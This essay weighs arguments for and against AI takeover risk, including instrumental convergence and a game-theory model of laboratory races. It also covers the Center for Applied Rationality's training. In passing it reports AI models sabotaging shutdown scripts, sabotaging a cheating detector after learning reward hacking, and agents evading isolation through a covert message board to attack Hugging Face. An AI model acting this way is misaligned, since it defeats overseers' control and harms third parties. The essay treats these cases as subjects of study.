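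### One goal without limit

Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximiser. *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a stationery company that instructs a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI turns all available matter, including us, into paper clips and the means of making them. Bostrom made the story absurd to show that even a trivial instruction could be fatal if nothing in the AI's goal protected people. O'Connell spent months listening to people who worried about this and wasn't convinced.

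Pinker puts the paperclip maximiser first among the scenarios he finds preposterous. The scenario does depend on strong assumptions that each extra clip is worth as much as the last, that nothing else matters enough to stop the AI, and that the AI always looks for the highest score it can get.

Giving the AI a second goal helps less than one might expect. Suppose it gains one point per clip and loses a billion points for each person it harms. If it harmed all eight billion people, it would lose 8 × 10¹⁸ points. The Earth contains enough iron for about 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram clips, so the AI would still gain more points than it lost by turning the planet into clips. A penalty of any fixed size can fail in this way if the reward has no limit.

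A limit on the reward helps much more. If the company needs 10,000 clips, the AI has no use for the Earth's core, although it might still take precautions to make sure it made that many, like the AI with the cauldron. It would also help if the AI accepted a good plan instead of seeking the best one. In the cauldron example, fetching water had an expected score of 0.95, so an AI that accepted anything above 0.9 could fetch the water and stop there. But disabling the off switch also scored above 0.9, so something else would have to make the AI prefer the harmless plan.

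Engineers train a chatbot on an enormous amount of human writing and then on many different tasks, rather than giving it one quantity to maximise in the world. The result looks like a bundle of habits, some of which conflict. This favours Pinker's position, because training doesn't normally seem to produce an AI that pursues a single goal.

Pinker also argued in *Enlightenment Now* that an AI smart enough to conquer the world would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand what people meant by an instruction. This is true, but the modern argument for AI risk doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. A con man, for example, understands what his victim wants. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that sums up both writers' positions, portrays Alexander as worried about goals that a machine's builders never intended. On that view, an AI could know exactly what its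 makers meant but have learned in training to care about something else.

### How much instrumental convergence proves

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power is useful for most goals. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines their results, including one by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021).

As a simplified example, suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten outcomes have random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so nine times in ten the AI has to stay on to get the best one. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of nine, it would be the best choice 99% of the time.

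The example assumes that the AI's values are random and that it always picks the best outcome. Developers don't choose values at random, and may be able to train an AI to value being switched off when people ask. Staying on is also much less extreme than conquering people. Turner now has doubts about this kind of work. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he warns against treating the reward in training as the AI's goal. Rewards change the AI's internal workings, and a theorem about the best way to earn a reward may not describe what the trained AI will do. This weakens the theorems, but it doesn't reduce the concern that an AI could develop unintended goals.

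Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. Some power is plausibly useful for almost any goal. More money would help most mountaineers, for instance, but very few try to take over a central bank, because it would be difficult and risky and they have other things to do. An AI that wants some resources might likewise stop well short of disempowering humanity.

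How tempting a takeover is depends a lot on how badly the AI expects to do without one. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of achieving its goal under human control. If it tries to take over and succeeds, its chance rises to 99.9%. If it tries and fails, people switch it off and it gets nothing. Trying is better only if

p × 0.999 > 0.95,

where p is its chance of winning, so it should try only if it is more than 95% sure of success. Now suppose people would stop it from getting most of what it wants, so that it has only a 10% chance under human control. It should then try if its chance of winning is just over 10%.

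An AI therefore has little reason to gamble on a takeover if its goals are mostly compatible with ours, and much more reason if they conflict. MIRI would say that a superintelligence would be almost certain to win, in which case even an AI with mostly compatible goals might try. Whether it would try depends again on the claims about capability, and on whether the AI cares about anything that a takeover would destroy.

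*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, also casts doubt on whether an AI would protect its goals from change. It argues that a rational agent need not try to keep its present goals. A man who gives up his ambition to be a pianist and then stops practising isn't being irrational, because he no longer has the goal that practising served. Someone who expects AIs to protect their goals can reply that an AI that wants the cauldron full at noon has a reason at eleven to prevent anyone from changing that goal. Rationality may not require the AI to act on that reason, but for predicting danger it matters more whether trained AIs do act on it.

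Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and calls the idea too murky to yield real predictions. Arepo, who admits to not being an expert, groups it with claims that people made before they had any evidence, few of which turned out well. A fair reply would be that AIs now exist and people can test them.

### What trained models do

Probably the clearest test of whether ordinary-looking training can produce unintended goals comes from Anthropic. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as making a program quit early so that the marking software records a success. They then trained the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because such cheating would earn full marks.

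The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began misbehaving in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers had it work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%.

This is good evidence for part of MIRI's third claim, since rewarding one thing taught the model something quite different. But the researchers had picked tasks that were easy to cheat at and given the model hints. Changing the instructions also removed most of the problem. That is encouraging, and it would be unexpected if the model had a fixed aim of its own.

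A second experiment, run in 2025, tested for self-preservation. Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the test. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they reported that o3 stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths.

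The model o3 may have been confused about which instruction mattered more, or it may have protected itself in order to finish its task, as instrumental convergence predicts. Both explanations could be true. But o3 was willing to give way when somebody told it to clearly enough, and the cauldron AI would not have been.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a larger, unplanned case. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal sees this as a small-scale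 version of the paperclip maximiser, because the agents pursued their task single-mindedly and broke the law without malice.

The comparison is reasonable. The agents took control of things nobody had given them, apparently to do well on a test. But Singal also describes a message in which one agent invited another to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath" (permanent deletion). An agent that sacrifices itself doesn't fit the prediction that AIs will try to survive. A believer in the theory could answer that one copy out of 1,200 matters little if the others carry on with the task. That may be right, but if survival and self-sacrifice both count as support for the theory, Arepo has some reason to call it vague. OpenAI also restricted what METR could examine, so METR's account of the agents' motives is provisional.

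These results make it hard to argue that AIs only do what their makers intend. They don't show a model with one lasting goal that it would take over the world to achieve, which is unsurprising, since nobody claims that the models of 2025 could take over the world. It would be more useful to know whether unintended behaviour becomes rarer or more coherent as models improve, which researchers can check by repeating such tests on each new model.

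### Pinker's second reply

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with the race ending of *AI 2027* and then turns to Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". They are certainly not as well founded as a life insurer's tables, because there is no record of how often civilisations survive building superintelligence. But a government deciding how much to spend on precautions has to judge how likely the danger is, even if it never writes down a number.

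Robbins also reports that Pinker sees some protection in AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. An AI that killed the engineers today would soon run out of power, but the AI in *AI 2027* waits until robots are running the factories. The protection Pinker describes is therefore real but could end, and when it does depends on how much people choose to automate. Pinker has long objected that such scenarios assume foolish humans, and whether they do depends partly on the companies that build AI.

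Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than the tone of their letters suggests. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. He concedes that he underestimated language models and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Under either man's proposals, outside inspectors would test new models. The two would probably disagree about precautions that required large sacrifices, because a one-in-five chance of extinction would justify giving up far more than the risk of another cyberattack would.

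### Grace, Deutsch and Mechanize

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who works on AI risk and takes it seriously, looked for weaknesses in the argument that AI is dangerous. One is that "goal-directed" can mean several things. Companies have good reasons to want AI that finishes its tasks, but not AI that tries to arrange the entire future to its liking. The argument for danger needs something closer to the second kind of AI. Its defenders can reply that harder and longer tasks will push AI in that direction, which is plausible but, again, needs testing.

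Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values must be disastrous. Image generators have learned to produce convincing human faces with no features missing, although nobody gave them a list of the parts. Perhaps AI will learn human values about as well. The usual reply is that generating typical faces is easier than learning a standard for faces that stays reliable when something searches for the image that scores highest on it. The image that a face detector rates highest may be a pattern that doesn't look like a face to anyone. So this objection, like the paperclip example, depends on how strongly the AI optimizes.

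Her third point is that the argument also seems to apply to large corporations, which have goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any one person, yet have not wiped us out. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or leave, and who have to live on the same planet as everybody else. If AIs did all of a corporation's work, most of those checks would disappear.

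The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has a more philosophical objection. He discussed AI and progress with Pinker in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise them. He thinks anyone who can do this can in principle understand anything that is understandable, so no machine could be beyond us in the way that we are beyond chimpanzees. A machine could think faster and remember more, but we could use computers to do that too. Deutsch also thinks that a machine that could guess at and criticise explanations would be a person. It would be strange if it could criticise every theory in physics but never question a goal such as making paper clips.

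However, being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee that one will change it. When a woman decides that her ambition has made her a bad mother, she is judging one thing she values by another. An AI that cared only about paper clips would have no other value by which to judge that goal. Speed is also a bigger problem than Deutsch's argument allows. If a superintelligence did two hundred years of thinking in a week, as MIRI imagines, being able to understand its plan after another two hundred years would help us little.

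Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against the theory. If an AI behaves badly, that confirms the danger, and if it behaves well, it may be hiding its real goals. Barnett and his colleagues also complain that critics accuse them of destroying the world but have no standard argument or agreed text for them to respond to. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer. A commenter on the essay replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who insist on empirical evidence and refuse to consider any other kind of argument.

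Bayes' theorem shows when believers would be cheating. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a certain model is dangerously misaligned. A dangerous model fails a safety test 20% of the time and a safe one fails 2% of the time. If it fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 81%.

If it passes, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 26%.

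Anyone who would worry much more if a model failed a test must worry at least slightly less if it passes. The decrease can be small, because a clever model may hide its goals. How small it should be depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the test. Researchers can roughly estimate this by training models to conceal a goal and asking other researchers, who don't know the goal, to find it.

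## The AI laboratories in 2026: poor reasoning or a race

Pinker already made the complaint that takeover stories assume foolish humans in *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract from the book, published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he argues that the stories need people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI, "yet so moronic" that they put it in charge of the universe without testing it. He expects engineers to develop AI gradually and test it before they use it, as they do with other technology. He says people should not build a computer that nobody could switch off.

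In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, published a year later, Pinker thinks people who fear AI write as if Western societies had never learned to prevent accidents. In the early twentieth century, these societies tolerated shocking numbers of deaths in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then studied the accidents and changed rules and designs, until death rates had fallen by more than 95% from their peaks.

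This is a good reason to expect engineers to learn from accidents. But they can do so only if people survive the accidents and there is time to apply the lessons before the next model arrives. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker expected plenty of time because he thought AI was progressing very slowly. He has since admitted that companies released products more recklessly than he expected. IT之家 reports that many of the people driving the race had long warned about the risks themselves.

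Pinker's admission is about products on sale, but the best-documented accident of 2026 happened while OpenAI was still doing the testing that he says will keep people safe.

### What OpenAI's staff missed

OpenAI gives its models hacking problems to find out what they can do and which safeguards they need. For the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, it left off safeguards that the customer versions have and relied on keeping the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this went wrong over about ten weeks.

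In May, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another. Late that month, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. But in early July, the leaders responsible for handling the agents' next disruption still didn't know about the board or understand what it meant.

Another warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity and staff traced it to agents using the message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

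The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems.

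Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's dates contradict this, but a detail in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) may explain the difference. He writes that OpenAI had finished its internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it heard the credentials were already invalid. Either way, about a week had passed since the attack.

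OpenAI had software that could have caught the agents earlier. It reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI ran it on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company later found that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Most of the evidence about the staff's mistakes comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is mainly about the agents, and its three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Forlini says they could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's copy of the report gives a start date of 26 June. Both periods exclude the sighting in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to notice what its agents had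 done. OpenAI's admissions are embarrassing enough to be believable, but outsiders can't tell whether it left out worse decisions.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, going back to April. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes one Anthropic model that wrongly believed it was in a simulation, and finds OpenAI's case more alarming because the model there knew what it was doing.

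### Judgement, procedure and competition

The clearest error of judgement was the staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue after they had found agents using a forbidden channel. They may have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test, and their decision looks worse in hindsight. Still, training in reasoning might have led somebody to ask what else was likely to be true if agents that should have been isolated were sending each other messages.

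The failure in May was more one of procedure than of reasoning. A team saw the warning signs, but the leaders who later had to respond didn't know what the signs meant because nobody had explained them. However well those leaders reasoned, they couldn't take the signs into account.

OpenAI has mostly responded with new procedures. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June a test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule may do more good than a course on reasoning, since it works even if the person on call is tired or has misjudged the danger. But people still have to follow it, and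 OpenAI already had an incident response plan before July.

Some of the trouble was technical. OpenAI found that during training it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating that its checks had missed, which probably encouraged more cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

It is harder to show that competition was to blame. OpenAI doesn't list it among the causes, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concentrates on gaps in monitoring and governance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, also launched an attack by accident while testing a model, according to the Hindustan Times. So people can make this sort of mistake without being in a commercial race. But competition may explain why OpenAI's monitoring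 had fallen behind its models, since computing power and staff used for monitoring aren't available for building the next model. It may also explain why OpenAI resumed testing within days of the July outage.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies. When several companies make similar mistakes, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as haste or a technology that nobody yet knows how to contain, than the particular people each one employs. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, blames reckless experiments and says that laboratories could avoid the harm by acting more responsibly. That is probably true of each individual experiment, but so many companies are unlikely to have all hired unusually reckless people.

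The events of 2026 therefore seriously weaken Pinker's objection. OpenAI did test its models, and the test caused the accident. The agents took control of Hugging Face's servers without anyone giving it to them. But OpenAI then studied the accident, published an account and changed its rules, which looks a lot like the safety culture Pinker describes.

### Promises and pauses

The companies' promises and signed agreements are stronger evidence of a race. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to pause therefore depends on how far behind its competitors are.

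Ignorance of the danger doesn't explain the change. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly given a 25% chance that AI dooms humanity or that things go very badly. Some critics think such warnings are marketing, or an attempt to get regulators to shut out smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* responds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013. That makes it more likely that he is sincere, but it also means he founded a company that builds AI despite believing in the danger.

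Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل يكون «الرجل الذي بقي» مفتاح إنقاذ العالم؟*, an article in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan, reports his view that Anthropic fully understands the gamble but is trapped in a race and believes that nobody else would act responsibly. Better reasoning might help with that last belief, because it flatters the people who hold it and, if three companies each think they are the most responsible, at least two of them are wrong.

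Many employees seem to want a way out of the race. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by 1,224 people who work at leading AI companies. The signers say that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they don't ask for a slowdown now.

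OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz thinks it shows that many employees are terrified, but the text doesn't go that far. As he points out, people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the risk or thinking it is time to act. The letter is better evidence that people inside the companies understand the competitive problem and don't think their employers can solve it alone.

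Some companies briefly paused some training unilaterally. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it moved staff to security and alignment. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, two days after it published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

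In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round its internet restrictions again. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports a new, broader pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in tests.

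The pauses don't seem to have delayed new products for long. By November, when Mowshowitz wrote *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had also brought in outside evaluators, whom Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded".

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that laboratories that want to slow down can just do it, according to the Hindustan Times. The pauses partly support him, since OpenAI stopped some of its most important work without anyone's permission and was still among the leaders afterwards. But it stopped for weeks at a time, and only after accidents that had led to investigations. A pause of several years would give competitors much longer to overtake a laboratory.

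### A game with two laboratories

A simple game with invented numbers shows how good reasoning can still lead to a race. Two laboratories each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. If either races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

If both laboratories pause, each gets 6. A laboratory that races alone gets 10 if there is no catastrophe, for an average of 10(1 − p). If both race, they share the market and each gets an average of 4(1 − p). A laboratory that pauses while the other races gets an average of 1(1 − p). The table gives these averages for four values of p.

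| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 7.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

At p = 0.1, racing is always the better choice. If the other laboratory pauses, racing gives 9 instead of 6, and if the other races, racing gives 3.6 instead of 0.9. So both race and get 3.6 each, although each would get 6 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither laboratory has misjudged the danger or reasoned incorrectly, so a course on cognitive bias would not change the outcome.

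At p = 0.5, each laboratory prefers to pause if the other does, because 6 is more than 5. But if the other races, racing still gives 2 and pausing only 0.5. Both pausing and both racing are now stable, and what a laboratory should do depends on what it expects of the other. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will pause. Pausing then gives it, on average,

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.8,

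and racing gives it

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8.

It should pause only if it is more than 60% confident in the other.

The change comes at p = 0.4, where racing alone is worth 6. Amodei's 25% is below this, and so is the 2% that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, once gave, according to Smith. With these payoffs, both men would race even if they were certain that the other would pause. Astral Codex Ten says Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%. At p = 0.8, a laboratory should pause if it is just over 13% confident that the other will too. Convincing evidence of great danger would therefore make a pause much easier to agree on, but evidence that raised a laboratory's estimate of p from 5% to 20% would make no difference with these payoffs.

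Accurate beliefs don't always favour a pause, either. If the true chance is 0.1 and both laboratories believe it is 0.5, their mistake could keep them both paused, and correcting it would start a race.

In the game, a catastrophe has a payoff of zero for each laboratory, though a decent person would count the deaths of billions as an enormous loss. At p = 0.1, if that payoff is below −30, each laboratory prefers to pause as long as the other does. It still has no reason to pause if the other races, because p is the same in the game whether one laboratory races or both do. If a second racer made catastrophe more likely, for example because each took less care in order to stay ahead, pausing alone could be worthwhile.

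The payoff of 1 for pausing alone may also be too low, at least for short pauses like OpenAI's. If it were 5, pausing would be the better reply to a racer at any p. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* calls race dynamics overthought and partly manufactured, and companies have an interest in claiming that they have no choice. Better reasoning could help leaders who had overestimated what they would lose by waiting to see that the loss is small enough to accept.

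### Checking and enforcing a pause

At p = 0.5, two laboratories that each wanted to pause would mainly need to know that the other had paused, and inspectors could tell them. At p = 0.1, inspection alone isn't enough, because a laboratory that knows its rival has paused gains 3 by racing. To deter it, the expected penalty for racing would have to be more than 3. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the penalty itself would have to be more than 6.

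Inspection could also work without fines if it were quick. If a laboratory secretly restarted, its rival would soon restart too, so the laboratory could expect something closer to 3.6 than to 9, and less than the 6 it gets from pausing. But this works only if the rival can catch up, and a laboratory whose AI had begun to speed up its own research might hope to get too far ahead for that.

Amodei's September proposals address parts of this problem. As The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) describes them, outside evaluators would work inside the companies to check that they keep their safety commitments, leading companies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He also wants an exemption from competition law, since a court might treat an agreement to slow down as illegal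 collusion.

The evaluators would need more freedom than METR had in August. If a company can choose which weeks the evaluators examine, its rivals have little reason to trust a clean report. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and it wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation.

Al Bayan describes two American bills that would add penalties. One, introduced in July, would require large developers to be able to shut their models down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow down or stop. A year of maximum fines would come to $7.3 billion, which a company might still pay if it expected to win the race. The other, announced in September, would ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to twenty years in prison and the dissolution of the offender's company. Prison is a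 stronger deterrent for the people who make the decisions, because they can't pass it on to shareholders as they can a fine.

American law can't make a Chinese laboratory pause. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that President Trump immediately rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown because it might give China the lead. At a Senate hearing that Mowshowitz covers, one senator argued that China would never let such systems get out of control and would stop on its own, while another said that China doesn't care about human life. Both senators were guessing what China would do, and in the game the other player's choice can matter as much as p. More accurate beliefs about China would be valuable, and inspections that both countries trusted would be a good way to get them.

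Somebody would still have to judge when to stop. Al Bayan points out that being able to switch a system off doesn't mean knowing when to do it, especially if the system is getting better at hiding what it does. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test. Neither a rival nor the lack of a treaty prevented them, but they looked at the evidence and decided they didn't need to.

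## The Center for Applied Rationality and trials of bias training

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012 to help people make fewer errors of judgement. CFAR is probably the most direct attempt yet to reduce the risk from AI by teaching people to reason better.

Rice and Naik, in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, quote a New York Times account of how CFAR began. Yudkowsky kept finding that people dismissed the risk from AI, and in 2011 Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to work out how to overcome this. A week-long "mini-camp", whose full title included existential risk, took place that summer, followed by a longer boot camp. CFAR became a separate charity but stayed close to MIRI. In 2015 it ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI, which helped MIRI recruit staff. In February 2018 the two organisations began running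 joint workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, and they held eight that year. The workshops combined reasoning exercises with sessions on forecasting AI and on the technical problems of making it safe.

CFAR's main workshops were for a wider public and focused much less on AI. Each lasted four and a half days and usually had about 32 participants. CFAR says they taught skills such as forming accurate beliefs, handling intellectual disagreements, finding motivation without self-deception, and getting things done. The first two skills are mostly epistemic rationality and the other two mostly instrumental, so a participant could get much better at finishing projects without getting better at judging evidence.

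### Two techniques

One of CFAR's standard techniques is the trigger-action plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. It is meant for people who know what they should do but forget to do it. A safety researcher might use one if she tends to accept good news about her own method too quickly.

1. She picks a habit she wants, in this case looking for evidence against her results.
2. She picks a trigger that she can't miss, such as typing the word "passed" in a test report.
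3. She picks a small action to follow it, such as writing one sentence on how a dangerous system could have passed the same test.
4. She imagines typing the word and then writing the sentence, and repeats this several times until the two seem to go together.

A resolution to "be more careful" tends to fail because it isn't tied to a particular moment. The plan supplies one, but it would work equally well for a bad habit, such as a researcher writing a reassuring sentence after every failed test.

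Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree. A belief is a crux if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the main question. Suppose Ana thinks a laboratory should pause a training run and Ben thinks the run should continue.

1. They agree on exactly what they disagree about. Here it is whether to stop this run this week, and not whether AI is dangerous in general.
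2. Each looks for a crux. Ana would let the run continue if she trusted the monitoring software to catch serious misbehaviour. Ben would stop it if he thought the software would miss a lot.
3. They notice that these are the same question, which makes it a double crux, and they drop the original argument.
4. They look for a way to answer it. For example, they could plant twenty examples of misbehaviour and agree beforehand that Ana will give way if the software catches at least nineteen, and Ben if it catches fewer than fifteen.
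5. If the result falls in between, or one of them finds that the answer doesn't change their mind after all, they look for another crux.

This is a sensible way to argue, and it would have been useful at OpenAI in June. It works best when the crux is something people can check within days. If the crux is whether China would keep to a treaty, it may help two people see what they disagree about, but they will still disagree.

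CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops* describes the workshops as "grown" rather than designed. Instructors watch people try a technique, check back with some of them weeks or months later, and revise whatever doesn't seem useful. Over several years this should produce techniques that people like and use. It is less likely to produce more accurate beliefs, because people usually don't notice when their beliefs become less accurate.

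### The dispute over the focus on AI

In December 2016 Salamon announced CFAR's turn towards people working on existential risk, who in her view needed better collective thinking more than they needed extra supporters. In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* she adds that creating a safe AI is a research problem, and that nobody yet holds opinions that others could simply copy in order to solve it. CFAR would therefore spread general thinking skills and not its own views. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of how accurate someone's forecasts are. (A commenter pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so the slogan asks for worse forecasts.)

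The argument is plausible, because if nobody can tell a sound safety proposal from a bad one, a thousand more supporters will mostly produce more bad ones. For much the same reason, MIRI doubts that a crash programme on alignment would succeed. Salamon also jokingly asked readers whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who had them. The joke is also an argument for choosing students by how much harm their mistakes could do.

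Some readers thought CFAR had misjudged what researchers lacked. Alyssa Vance suggested in the comments that CFAR's circle was short of imagination. A friend of hers had proposed starting a new country by taking nuclear power plants to Antarctica and melting the ice. Vance thought the idea was stupid, but about six months later the friend had come up with a profitable business plan and carried it out. If AI safety research needs new ideas, training that mainly makes people better at spotting flaws could slow that research down.

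A more serious objection was that a group committed to one conclusion will come to favour methods that support it. In the discussion of *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a reader who agreed that AI safety was important still worried that participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's view of it instead of thinking it through. Someone who had enjoyed a workshop that May was sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI, and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be, although the two shared staff and offices.

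This could happen even if everyone at CFAR were honest. Suppose instructors try two exercises. In one, students picture the people who would never be born if humanity died out, and in the other, they look up how often past predictions of catastrophe came true. Students probably leave the first more worried about AI and the second less worried. Instructors who are sure that AI is dangerous may feel that the first exercise helped students see clearly and that the second failed. If they keep whatever seems useful, after a few years the course would lead students towards the instructors' opinion without anybody intending it.

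If a course made people worse at judging the risk from AI, the harm could also go unnoticed for years. Groups that work on climate change can measure temperature, but no comparable measurement shows whether the risk from AI has gone up or down.

Salamon replied nine days after the announcement. She wrote that CFAR would give participants the information they would want from their own point of view, even if staff thought some of it misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers, whatever those thinkers believed, and avoid any method that would work less well if participants knew how it worked. But she said CFAR was too small to serve every cause equally and would choose whom to invite with AI in mind. It would keep running general workshops, partly because she valued an independent community of people interested in reasoning and partly because it needed the fees. She admitted that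 she had handled the matter badly with two of her co-founders, who had joined to build an organisation neutral between causes.

These are good rules, and the rule about methods excludes most deliberate manipulation. They are less useful for the two exercises, because an instructor could explain the first exercise fully and it would still make students more worried. To guard against that, CFAR would need people who disagree with it to help choose the exercises or the tests of whether they work.

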